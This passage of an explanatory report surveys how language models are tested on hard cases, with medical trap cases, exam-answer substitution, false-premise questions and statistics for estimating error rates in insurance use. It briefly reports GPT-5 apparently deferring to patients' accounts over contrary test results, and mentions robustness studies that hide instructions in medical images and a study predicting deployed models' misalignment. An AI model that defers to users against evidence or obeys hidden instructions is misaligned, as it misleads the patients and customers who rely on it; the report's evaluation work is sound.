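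The main score, the trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model repeated the first case's diagnosis for the trap case, counting only pairs whose first case it diagnosed correctly. The table shows this rate for six of the 15 models. It also shows how often each model switched to the right diagnosis and how often it gave a third diagnosis, both calculated from the published scores.

| Model | First case right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Gave a third diagnosis |
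|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 41% | 54% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and so fall into the trap more often. The last two columns suggest a different reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, but it gave a third diagnosis instead and found the new one no more often. None of the 15 models switched correctly in more than 30% of these pairs, whatever their general ability. A hospital that chose a model by its trap rate alone might therefore get one that makes more varied mistakes rather than fewer.

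The expected diagnoses are reasonable but not certain. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%, with a kappa of 0.79. However, they judged whether a stated diagnosis was appropriate, which is easier than reaching it unaided. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. A valid pair had to pass all seven checks, but only 94.3% passed the hardest one, so at most 94.3% can have been valid, not 96.1%.

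In the chest-pain pair, a past clot makes a clot in the lung more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would probably order a scan before choosing either. A model that named both and recommended the scan would be giving good advice, but the test scores a single diagnosis. The first cases are also hard because the two diseases are almost equally probable. Even a model that read the case perfectly would often pick the wrong one, which may be why no model got much more than half of the first cases right.

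### Ignoring the fact or explaining it away

Chen and colleagues also sorted the failures of three models by what each model wrote before answering. GPT-5's errors fell into three groups:

- In 35%, it never mentioned the decisive fact. For the chest-pain patient, such an answer would leave out the old clot.
- In 43%, it mentioned the fact but did too little with it, for example by listing the clot and then diagnosing a collapsed lung anyway.
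- In 22%, it explained the fact away, for example by inventing a reason why the clot doesn't matter.

GPT-5 therefore mentioned the decisive fact in about two-thirds of its errors, and highlighting that fact in the record would probably not have been enough to prevent them. GPT-5 also sorted the errors into groups, and human experts who checked a sample largely agreed with its sorting. The groups depend on the model's written reasoning, which can be a poor guide to what determined its answer, as the clinical-trial experiments in the previous section showed.

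The researchers built ECR-Agent to counter these failures. It makes the model list each finding as present, absent or not mentioned, look up evidence that distinguishes between the likely diseases, and consider what other findings to expect with each disease. With Qwen3-32B, ECR-Agent got both cases right in 24% of pairs, compared with 12% for the model alone.

Most of that gain came from the first case in each pair, where accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. When ECR-Agent got the first case right, it switched correctly on the second 35% of the time, compared with 29% for the model alone. An older system, in which copies of the same model take different roles and debate the case, also reached 35%, though it got far fewer first cases right. ECR-Agent also had the advantage of having practised on 853 cases built in the same way as the test.

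In another test, the model must find a decisive fact itself. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to each question so that a different option became correct. One question was about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient who weighs 50 kg. MedGemma 27B changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units and made the target option correct. In a question about bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

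Only 228 of the 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma did best, succeeding in 63% of its attempts, though it had answered 87% of the original questions correctly. The target answer was the first option that differed from the model's own, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Language models, mainly GPT-4o mini, did all the judging, and no clinician checked their judgments.

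The same experiment tested the opposite fault, reacting to a fact that should not matter. When the researchers added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex, 20% of answers changed. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the added sentence also described the patient as 45 years old whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the question was about a newborn. A better test would add only the irrelevant fact. Testers need cases with irrelevant edits as well as trap cases, because a model that changed its diagnosis after every edit would never make the mistake of repeating the original diagnosis.

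### Removing the right option

A model can score well on a multiple-choice test by picking the option that looks most familiar. Answer substitution checks for this by replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". A model that knows the answer should reject all the other options. Bedi and colleagues used this method on medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

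In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) applied it to exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They tested 21 models, none of them a flagship commercial system such as GPT-5 or Claude. The table shows some results from the Polish version of the final exam for medical graduates.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced by "none" |
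|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 75.7% | 10.2% |
| MediPhi (medical) | 33.5% | 61.0% |

Qwen3.5-122B scored highest on the original questions, but it must still have missed at least 40% of the altered versions of questions it had answered correctly. There are signs of progress, though. Qwen3.5-9B is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and has about an eighth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The two scored about the same on the original questions, but Qwen3.5-9B chose "none" three times as often when that was the correct answer.

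MediPhi's improvement probably doesn't reflect understanding. "None" is the right choice in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Lasik and colleagues suspect that MediPhi favours that option in Polish, since its score on the English version fell from 63% to 20%. Adding questions where "none" is offered but wrong would expose this bias.

Removing the correct option makes "none" right only if all the other options are wrong. When a question asks for the best treatment, the second-best option may become defensible once the best is removed. Lasik and colleagues selected the questions automatically by their wording, and acknowledge that this can leave errors. They also limited most replies to an option's label, so the models had no room to work through the choices. A model that reasons before answering might do better.

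In the same study, Qwen3.5-122B's scores fell by 28 points on English exams and 31 on Polish ones, but these figures average the effects of answer substitution and two other changes. The other two require the model to select every correct statement or every correct option, with no credit for a partly right selection. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether a model recognises that the right option is missing.

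### Patients whose accounts conflict with the evidence

A patient's own account can also support a familiar but wrong conclusion. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) included 40 cases in which the patient's account conflicts with other evidence. In one, the patient firmly denies drinking, but blood tests show liver damage typical of alcohol. The model should notice the conflict and give the tests more weight.

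Seven models answered a tidy clinical version of each case and a version closer to how patients talk. The right answer was meant to be the same for both. The table gives the results for the four largest models.

| Model | Right on the tidy version | Right on the patient's version | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 9 | 5 |
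| Qwen3-Max | 40 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 34 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5 reversed nine of its 33 correct assessments, or 27.3%, compared with two of 34 for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training made it too agreeable, so it deferred to the patient. In five of the nine cases, the other three models in the table kept the right answer.

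However, GPT-5 also corrected five of its earlier mistakes. If the patient's version and the tidy one were equally hard for it, 14 changed answers would still split nine to five or more unevenly about 42% of the time. The data therefore don't show that the patient's version made GPT-5 less accurate, although it got fewer of the patients' versions right than the other three models did.

It is also unclear what changed between the versions. According to the paper, the tidy version is consistent and the patient's version introduces a contradiction, but the published example has the contradiction in both. A patient says their diabetes is well controlled, yet has blurred vision and itchy skin and wakes up hungry at night. The tidy version also explains what these symptoms probably mean. The patient's version leaves this out and ends by suggesting that it is "probably just age", which tests whether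 a model can spot the problem without help and resist a harmless explanation.

Large models handled rambling case descriptions well. In another 40 cases, they had to identify the most urgent problem, such as a sudden stab of chest pain that a patient mentions in passing while worrying about hair loss. All four were right on 39 of the tidy versions and 38 of the rambling ones.

Shen and colleagues also scored how well models extracted facts from accounts padded with irrelevant details, but the published scores can't be right. Their formula multiplies two proportions, each at most 1, and divides the product by a logarithm of the reply's length. Even a perfect reply of one token (a word or part of a word) would score only about 3.3, but the paper reports scores above 6.

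Further training on medical text did not help a small model, Qwen3-8B, with contradictions. The original model got 26 of the patients' versions right, and the medically trained model got 20. The medically trained model also reversed half of the assessments it had first got right. Training on a field's usual cases may strengthen the usual pattern, as it did for the political codebooks described earlier, but this comparison involves only one small model and one training recipe.

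### Rare diseases and misleading first findings

Real cases can break a familiar pattern without any editing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, used 54 difficult emergency cases from a hospital in Beijing. In 22 of them, the patient had a disease that affects fewer than one person in 10,000. In 24, the first findings were misleading, and in 11, a treatment had caused the harm. (Three cases belonged to more than one group.)

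Six models answered each case three times between August and December 2025. Two emergency physicians marked the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. An answer failed if its average mark on any of the three was 3 or lower.

| Model | Rare disease | Misleading first findings | Harm from treatment | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
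| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1% | 6.9% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 6.9% | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.8% | 26.4% | 18.2% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4 | 33.3% | 23.6% | 18.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.9% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 30.4% |

A failure in the first column doesn't always mean that the model missed the disease, because an answer with the right diagnosis but poor treatment also failed. The study had no matching set of common diseases, so it can't show that rarity caused the failures. The instructions were in Chinese, which may have favoured the DeepSeek models, but that can't explain the gap between the two. DeepSeek R1 had more training in reasoning than V3.1, but reasoning alone is not enough, because GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 are also reasoning models.

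In one case, a 76-year-old man had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggested a stroke. But his blood pressure differed between his arms, and a blood test was abnormal. He had a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, so standard stroke drugs that prevent or dissolve clots could have killed him. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 noticed the difference in blood pressure but attributed it to another condition, which is the kind of explaining away that Chen and colleagues describe. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each recognised the danger in two attempts and recommended a potentially fatal drug in the third.

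Liu and colleagues counted an answer as dangerous if any of its average marks was 2 or lower. Of the 972 answers, 44 were dangerous, and most of these were isolated. In 34 combinations of model and case, at least one of the three answers was dangerous, but in 27 of these only one was. GPT-5.1's 12 dangerous answers all came from different cases. Asking again would therefore expose many of these errors, unlike the stable errors that occur when a definition is missing. A test that asks only once could easily miss the isolated errors.

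The individual percentages are uncertain because the two physicians' total marks for an answer, out of 15, often differed by two or three points, and one hospital's hardest cases may not resemble another's. The safest conclusion is that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 gave dangerous answers less often than the other four models taken together (1.5% compared with 6.0%).

### False statements inside a question

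People often ask questions that rest on a mistaken belief. A homeowner might ask, "My policy covers burst pipes however long I'm away, so do I need to drain the system?" The familiar response is to answer the question as asked, but a good response corrects the belief first.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 questions of this kind about health, finance and law. Each begins "As we know", states something false and then asks a question. A reply counts as correct if it would make a reader realise that the statement was false. GPT-5-mini graded the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample.

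GPT-5 corrected the false statement in 90.2% of cases on average. The other five models, all open-weight, averaged between 69.3% and 78.2%. GPT-5's lowest score was 82%, on advanced finance questions, and it scored at least 87% in every other category. GPT-5 also helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

Qwen3-Next-80B scored 94.7% and GPT-5 scored 91.4% when every question for which any model produced an empty or garbled reply was left out. With such replies counted as failures, Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 73.3%. This lower figure is more relevant to actual use, because a customer who receives an empty reply hasn't received a correction.

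Some failures on this test are not really misreadings. One question states that the police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, then asks who authorises a search warrant. Five of the six models failed it, but answering that a judge authorises the warrant is correct and doesn't rely on the false statement. Whether the statement is false also depends on the country, which the question doesn't name.

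Other questions do depend on the false statement. In one, the false statement is that the first successful organ transplant was a heart, and the question is who performed the first successful heart transplant. A reader who gets only the surgeon's name may conclude that this was also the first organ transplant. GPT-5 was the only model to correct the false statement.

An insurance tester should score the two kinds of question separately. If the homeowner with the mistaken belief about burst pipes asks whether to drain the system, a reply that ignores the belief could lead directly to an uninsured loss. If the same homeowner asks for the claims telephone number, the reply can be accurate without a correction, though one would still help. The suite also needs questions that begin with true statements, to catch a model that disputes everything.

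### Tests that adapt to the model

The tests so far change each case in ways the tester fixed in advance. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, instead had a language model keep altering a medical exam question until the model under test got it wrong or the attempts ran out. Even the strongest model tested eventually failed on altered versions of most questions it had first answered correctly.

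Because the procedure searches for a change that causes an error, its failure rate can't be compared with GPT-5's trap rate or with the results on rare diseases. The rate measures how easily someone can find a damaging change to a question. How often patients or doctors would produce one depends on how realistic the changes are, which the next section covers. Some changes only add distracting details, but others change the right answer by reversing the question, for example by asking which treatment is not suitable. A model that fails a reversed question may know the medicine but have trouble with the word "not", as many models did in the insurance disputes.

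## What does a failure rate on hard cases say about ordinary use?

A tester can infer little about ordinary use from a failure rate on hard cases alone. Hard cases show which mistakes a model makes, but customers mostly ask easier questions and so see a much lower error rate. A tester can estimate the customers' rate by measuring the error rate for each type of case and weighting it by that type's share of real questions.

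Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two kinds of testing to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, while an examiner watches a drive meant to resemble everyday driving. The number of mistakes in lessons would therefore be a poor predictor of how often the learner will make one on the road.

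### Weighting each type of case

Suppose an insurer's assistant answers three types of question. The numbers are invented.

| Type of question | Share of real questions | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| Depends on an exception | 4% | 15% | 60 |
| Depends on a redefined term | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| All | 100% | 1.95% | 195 |

If type k makes up a share wₖ of the questions and the model gets a fraction eₖ of them wrong, the overall error rate is

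Σ wₖeₖ = (0.95 × 1%) + (0.04 × 15%) + (0.01 × 40%) = 1.95%

A suite with equal numbers of each type would give a failure rate of 18.7%, the plain average of 1%, 15% and 40%. That is almost ten times the rate customers see from the same model.

The insurer still needs the three separate rates. The overall figure doesn't show that just over half of the errors come from 5% of the questions, or that a customer whose question depends on a redefined term has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

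The overall error rate also changes with the mix of questions. If a hard winter raised the share of exception questions from 4% to 12%, mostly about frozen pipes, and routine questions fell to 87%, the error rate would rise to about 3.1% with no change in the model. The rate also depends on what kinds of insurance a company sells. In *InsClaimBench*, Kimi-K2.6 made the right payment decision on 86.80% of motor claims but only 69.91% of medical ones, so its average is a poor guide for a company that sells only one of these.

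The number of faults is no better a guide to the error rate. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### When the shares are unknown

If the insurer doesn't know what share of questions falls into each category, it knows only that its overall error rate is between 1% and 40%. Even rough limits on those shares narrow the range. If exceptions make up 2% to 8% of questions and redefined terms 0.5% to 3%, the overall rate is between about 1.5% and 3.3%.

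A log of past questions can supply the limits, but rare types need a large sample. If a reviewer sorts 200 logged questions and finds two that depend on a redefined term, the true share could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems made of several language models, estimates the shares from a usage log and accounts for their uncertainty in the final failure rate. The insurer should do the same and report the failure rate as a range.

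Researchers often lack even a log of real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no data on real use, so it used existing benchmarks instead. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of the paper's reading tests and 55.2% on another. Its expected accuracy would be about 73% if questions came equally from the two tests, but about 87% if nine in ten came from the easier one.

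The insurer can also avoid estimating shares by testing the model on a random sample of real questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model, then counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predictions based on these counts with the new model's behaviour in real use.

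They also tried predicting from a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. When the real rate of a problem changed by at least half, these hard prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. The random sample was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of problem. These were safety failures rather than misread documents, but the result is good evidence that a collection of past failures is a poor predictor of problems in ordinary use, even when every prompt in it came from a real user.

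The random sample had weaknesses too. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but for the newest model, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate on average, since many rates barely changed. One problem was also 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the test set-up didn't match the live system. An insurer that reruns last month's questions should therefore run them through the whole system, including the search component and the current policies.

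Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of real-world misalignment were off by a factor of about three on average, and were far worse for problems involving tools and multi-step tasks. Old public conversations would probably be a poor substitute for questions about a particular insurer's policies.

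### Tests found by searching for failures

A random sample contains few hard cases. Testers can include more of them and still estimate the ordinary error rate if they know how likely each question was to be selected. This is called importance sampling. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 logged questions as likely to involve an exception or a definition. The testers check every second flagged question (250) and every fiftieth of the rest (190). Each error found among the flagged questions stands for two in the log, and each error found among the rest stands for 50. If the testers find 30 errors among the flagged questions and two among the rest, the estimate is (30 × 2) + (2 × 50) = 160 errors in 10,000 questions, or 1.6%.

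The two errors on routine questions contribute more to this estimate than the 30 on hard ones, and a third routine error would have raised it to 2.1%. An insurer therefore has to check many routine questions to get a precise overall rate, but it should spend its time on hard ones if it wants to understand misreadings.

Importance sampling doesn't work for cases found by searching for failures, because nobody knows how likely customers are to ask those questions. If a tool tries 2,000 wordings and keeps the 50 that the model gets wrong, the suite's failure rate is 100%. Dividing 50 by 2,000 doesn't give the rate customers would see either, because the tool steered towards wordings that cause errors. Weighting by type doesn't help, since the 50 cases are the worst of their type and not a fair sample. They prove that a fault exists, but to learn how often it matters, the tester has to draw new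 questions of the same type without regard to how the model answers them.

### What zero failures proves

A model that passes every test may still have a fault that the tests happened to miss. If it fails a fraction p of all questions, the chance that it passes n independent, randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

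p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n test cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. After 300 passes and no failures, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that exactly 299 clean trials are needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence.

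The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when a model passes all 20 cases. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so with no failures it gives a margin of zero, even though the model could still fail on other cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for test suites with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The 1% limit applies only to the mix of questions in the test. In the invented example, 300 random questions would include about three that depend on a redefined term. Passing all three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on such questions. Collecting 300 of them at random would take about 30,000 questions, so it makes sense to write them deliberately. If the model passed 300 independent ones, failures on such questions could add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate.

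A hard case can also provide much stronger evidence than an ordinary one. Kaur shows that the value of a pass depends on how differently a good system and a bad one would do. Suppose a bad system fails a test 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass then reduces the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. If the bad system fails one time in 1,000 and the good one fails one time in 2,000, the same reduction takes about 4,400 passes. In the invented clause, a burst-pipe claim after a 31-day absence is a strong test of the 30-day sentence, while a fire in an occupied house doesn't test it.

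### Why ten versions of a claim are not ten tests

The rule of three assumes independent questions, but testers often write several versions of one claim. A model that misunderstands an exclusion will probably fail most of the versions that depend on it, so the second version adds less information than the first.

The design effect measures how much information is lost. For groups of m cases, where ρ is the correlation between the results for two cases in the same group, it is

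design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*InsClaimBench* has 3,780 cases in 375 families, about ten per family. If the correlation within families, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect is about 5.5, and the 3,780 cases carry as much information as about 680 independent ones. This multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 5.5. For a model that decides 80% of claims correctly, the margin grows from about 1.3 percentage points either way to about 3.

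The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If all the cases in a family always had the same result, there would be only 375 independent results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives real figures for a mathematics test that asks each question in ten languages. Allowing for this grouping made the margin of error 1.88 times as wide, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. At that correlation, the insurance cases would be equivalent to about 1,060 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the margin became three times as wide.

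Minimal pairs can have the opposite effect. A model that refuses every claim passes one half of each pair and fails the other, so the results within a pair are negatively correlated. The tester should therefore calculate the correlation from the model's actual results. A simpler method is to resample whole families when estimating the margin of error, as *InsClaimBench* does when it compares claims written by different models. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for these calculations and notes that researchers still often publish scores without a margin of error.

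Dependence between cases also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If 300 passes come from 30 claims with ten versions each, and the correlation is again 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent passes. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 5.5%, instead of the 1% it would give for 300 independent passes. Asking the same 30 questions ten times each has the same problem, because repetition shows how much the model's answers vary but still covers only 30 situations.

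### Are the test cases realistic?

Weighting assumes that the test cases resemble what users send. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, May 2026) examined this assumption. It reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to September 2025 that tested whether language models used in medicine still perform well on difficult or altered inputs. Two physicians judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly ask each study's questions in routine work. A question could contain a mistake and still count as plausible, because patients misremember things and records have gaps.

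Only 11 of the 33 studies used plausible tests throughout. Three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and the other 19 used implausible ones. In 15 of those 19, the main problem was that the tests were designed to deceive, such as by hiding instructions in a medical image or asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right. Three used inputs that don't occur in clinical work, such as a record with the important words replaced by "[MASK]". The last swapped basic facts about the patient, such as sex. Involving experts did not guarantee realism. Of the 33 studies, 19 reported involving experts, and only eight of those had plausible designs.

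The implausible tests may inflate failure rates. A model that fails on "[MASK]" might do well on a record marked "not documented". Chang and colleagues did not compare failure rates on plausible and implausible tests, so we can't tell from their review how large this effect is. Artificial cases can also make a model look better than it is, as the tidy patient histories described earlier may do.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. The physicians classed a study of whether small talk distracts ChatGPT as having deceptive intent, although small talk is common in real consultations. Swapping a patient's sex is also less artificial than it sounds, because the model sees one patient at a time and each version can be an ordinary patient. The same is true of most minimal pairs. A tester should therefore ask whether each case could occur on its own.

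One of the studies judged implausible was an earlier version of work by Pan and colleagues, whose system keeps altering exam questions until a model fails. Their 2026 paper adds a second set of tests based on HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health scenarios that 262 physicians helped write. These scenarios are more realistic than exam questions, but the system still uses them to search for failures.

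The best argument for testing unusual cases is that they may cause most of the harm. Suppose that in the invented example a routine error costs £50 to fix, an error about an exception £5,000 and an error about a redefined term £2,000. Per 10,000 questions, the routine errors would cost £4,750 and the others £380,000. The hard cases would account for almost 99% of the cost, although they make up only 5% of the questions. Chang and colleagues accept that stress tests are essential for finding dangerous failures, and recommend using them alongside plausible tests.

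Testing a rare case can be justified if an error would cause a large loss, as when a pipe bursts in a house that has stood empty for 31 days. An input that no customer or clinician would ever send adds nothing to the expected loss, however badly the model handles it. Testing such an input may reveal a weakness worth investigating, but the result shouldn't count towards an estimate of errors in ordinary use.

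### How results go out of date

Developers may train later models on a published test's questions and answers, and those models may then recall an answer without using the document. A tester can check for this by changing the document. If a published test uses the 30-day limit in the invented clause, the tester can raise the limit to 45 days and ask about a burst pipe after an absence of 40 days. A model that still answers "not covered" may be recalling the published case, though it could also be applying a limit common in other policies. New cases about unfamiliar clauses help distinguish these explanations.

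Developers also deliberately train models on failures, which is often the best use for them. Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025) did this with three commercial contracts in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, a project involving researchers at the insurer AXA. A strong model and a small one, Llama 3 8B, answered the same questions about a contract. The strong model then compared the answers and rewrote each question to widen the difference between them. After several rounds, the researchers trained the small model on the final questions, using the strong model's answers as the reference.

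Training on questions aimed at its weaknesses raised the small model's accuracy from 69.5% to 82.7%. Training on difficult questions that the strong model had written without feedback about those weaknesses raised it only to 75.8%, so the targeting helped substantially. Grari and colleagues measured accuracy on 491 questions from LegalBench, a separate public test of legal reasoning. On the training questions, the small model could have scored well by repeating answers it had learned.

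The 491 questions were about the same three contracts, however, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at reading contracts in general. The method also relies on the strong model's answers, so if the strong model misreads an exception, the small one learns the same misreading. If the strong model also marked the test, it would count that misreading as correct.

Results also go out of date when the system changes, so a clean result on 300 cases in March may no longer hold after an update. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, improved on the spacecraft cases described earlier without any change of name. Zhao points out that the model is only one part of what a tester measures. The instructions, search component, filters and rules for choosing which model answers a question can also change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of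 one OpenAI model than between that model and the next, although changes to its instructions and other adjustments may explain part of this.

### Held-out cases and retesting

The usual protection against training on the test is to hold some cases out, keeping them from everyone who adjusts the system. The tester should hold out either all of a family of similar cases or none of it. If the developer trains on a claim about a pipe that burst after 31 days, a held-out version with 32 days and a different surname hardly tests anything new. To find out whether the model can handle a new policy, the tester has to hold out every case about that policy.

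Held-out cases become less useful as a test the more they are used. Each time the developer changes the system in response to a score, a little information about the cases reaches the system, even if nobody reads them. The tester can slow this by reporting only the score for each type of case and by regularly replacing some cases. If the developer has to see a case to fix a fault, the tester should move it permanently to the known set and write a new one to replace it.

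The known set is still useful for retesting after each change to the model, instructions, search component or policy documents. The tester can also rerun it on a fixed schedule, because a supplier may change the model without telling anyone. To check whether the set would reveal a fault, the tester can plant one, as in the AdaT² experiments, and see whether the set detects it.

Comparing results case by case detects changes better than comparing two total scores, because it removes the differences in difficulty between cases. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, and it works equally well for two versions of a system. Suppose that after an update, 12 independent cases change from right to wrong and four change from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. That evidence is too weak to prove that the system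 has become worse, but it justifies reading the 12 new errors. If nine of them involve the 30-day sentence, the tester can write fresh cases about that sentence and run them on both versions.

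## How do test findings change what a system may do and who checks it?

After testing, a hospital, insurer or law firm can release the system, repair and retest it, limit it to fewer tasks, send some types of case to people, or decide not to deploy it. The overall failure rate is a poor basis for this choice, because one wrong answer may cost a customer nothing while another may leave them paying for a new roof. The organisation also needs to know how harmful and how frequent each kind of error is, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely someone is to notice it in time.

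| Choice | When it makes sense | Example under the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The remaining errors are cheap, easy to undo or easy to notice | A letter calls an attached garage an "outbuilding", but the payment is right |
| Repair and retest | The tester knows the cause, and the repair doesn't break other cases | The search component leaves out the definition of "dwelling" |
| Narrow the tasks | The errors occur in a task that people can keep | The system may approve claims but not refuse them |
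| Send some cases to people | Software can recognise the type of case, and people do better on it | Any claim after an absence of more than 30 days |
| Do not deploy | The errors are serious, and neither repair nor review prevents enough of them | The system often gives owners wrong advice about cover before a long trip |

How soon a person has to check an answer depends on whether an error in it can be reversed. An insurer that wrongly refuses a fire claim can still pay it a month later, so a weekly review of refusals may be soon enough. But an owner who is wrongly told that the policy covers burst pipes may leave for the winter without draining them, and it is too late to drain them once they have frozen, so a person has to check that answer before the customer gets it.

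People can easily overestimate the chance that someone will notice an error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the actual policy, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

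Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its site and seeing no reason why customers should check one part against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so this may not have been a language model, and one small-claims ruling doesn't settle the law elsewhere. Still, an insurer would be unwise to assume that linking to the policy will protect it when its system makes a mistake.

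Speaking to an employee didn't expose the error either. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late requests. The error was discovered because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the refund for months. Testing with a minimal pair of refund requests, one made before the trip and one after, would probably have revealed it much sooner.

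### A rare refusal and a common slip

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. An insurer's system decides 10,000 property claims a year, and testing has found two faults.

The first is that the system sometimes applies the 30-day sentence to damage that water didn't cause. Only 40 claims a year involve a fire or vandalism after a long absence, and the system wrongly refuses six of them (15%). The average loss is £20,000. Two of the six customers complain and get their money, and the other four accept the refusal.

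The second fault is that 500 of the 2,000 letters a year that mention an attached garage call it an "outbuilding". The payments are right, and each mistake costs about £2 in time spent on phone calls to clear up the confusion.

A claims handler can review a case for £25 and catches 60% of errors. Reviewing a type of case is worthwhile if

e × u × r × L > c

where e is the system's error rate on that type, u is the chance that an error would otherwise go uncorrected, r is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss it causes and c is the cost of one review. The left-hand side is the loss that an average review prevents:

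- for claims after a long absence, 0.15 × 2/3 × 0.6 × £20,000 = £1,200
- for letters about garages, 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 × £2 = £0.30

Reviewing all 40 claims would cost £1,000 a year and prevent about £48,000 of loss. Reviewing the 2,000 letters would cost £50,000 and save £600, even though the error in the letters is more than 80 times as common as the one in the claims. The insurer should review the claims and leave the letters unreviewed until somebody can correct the template.

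The £48,000 is the customers' loss. The insurer keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so if it counted only its own costs, the fault would look profitable.

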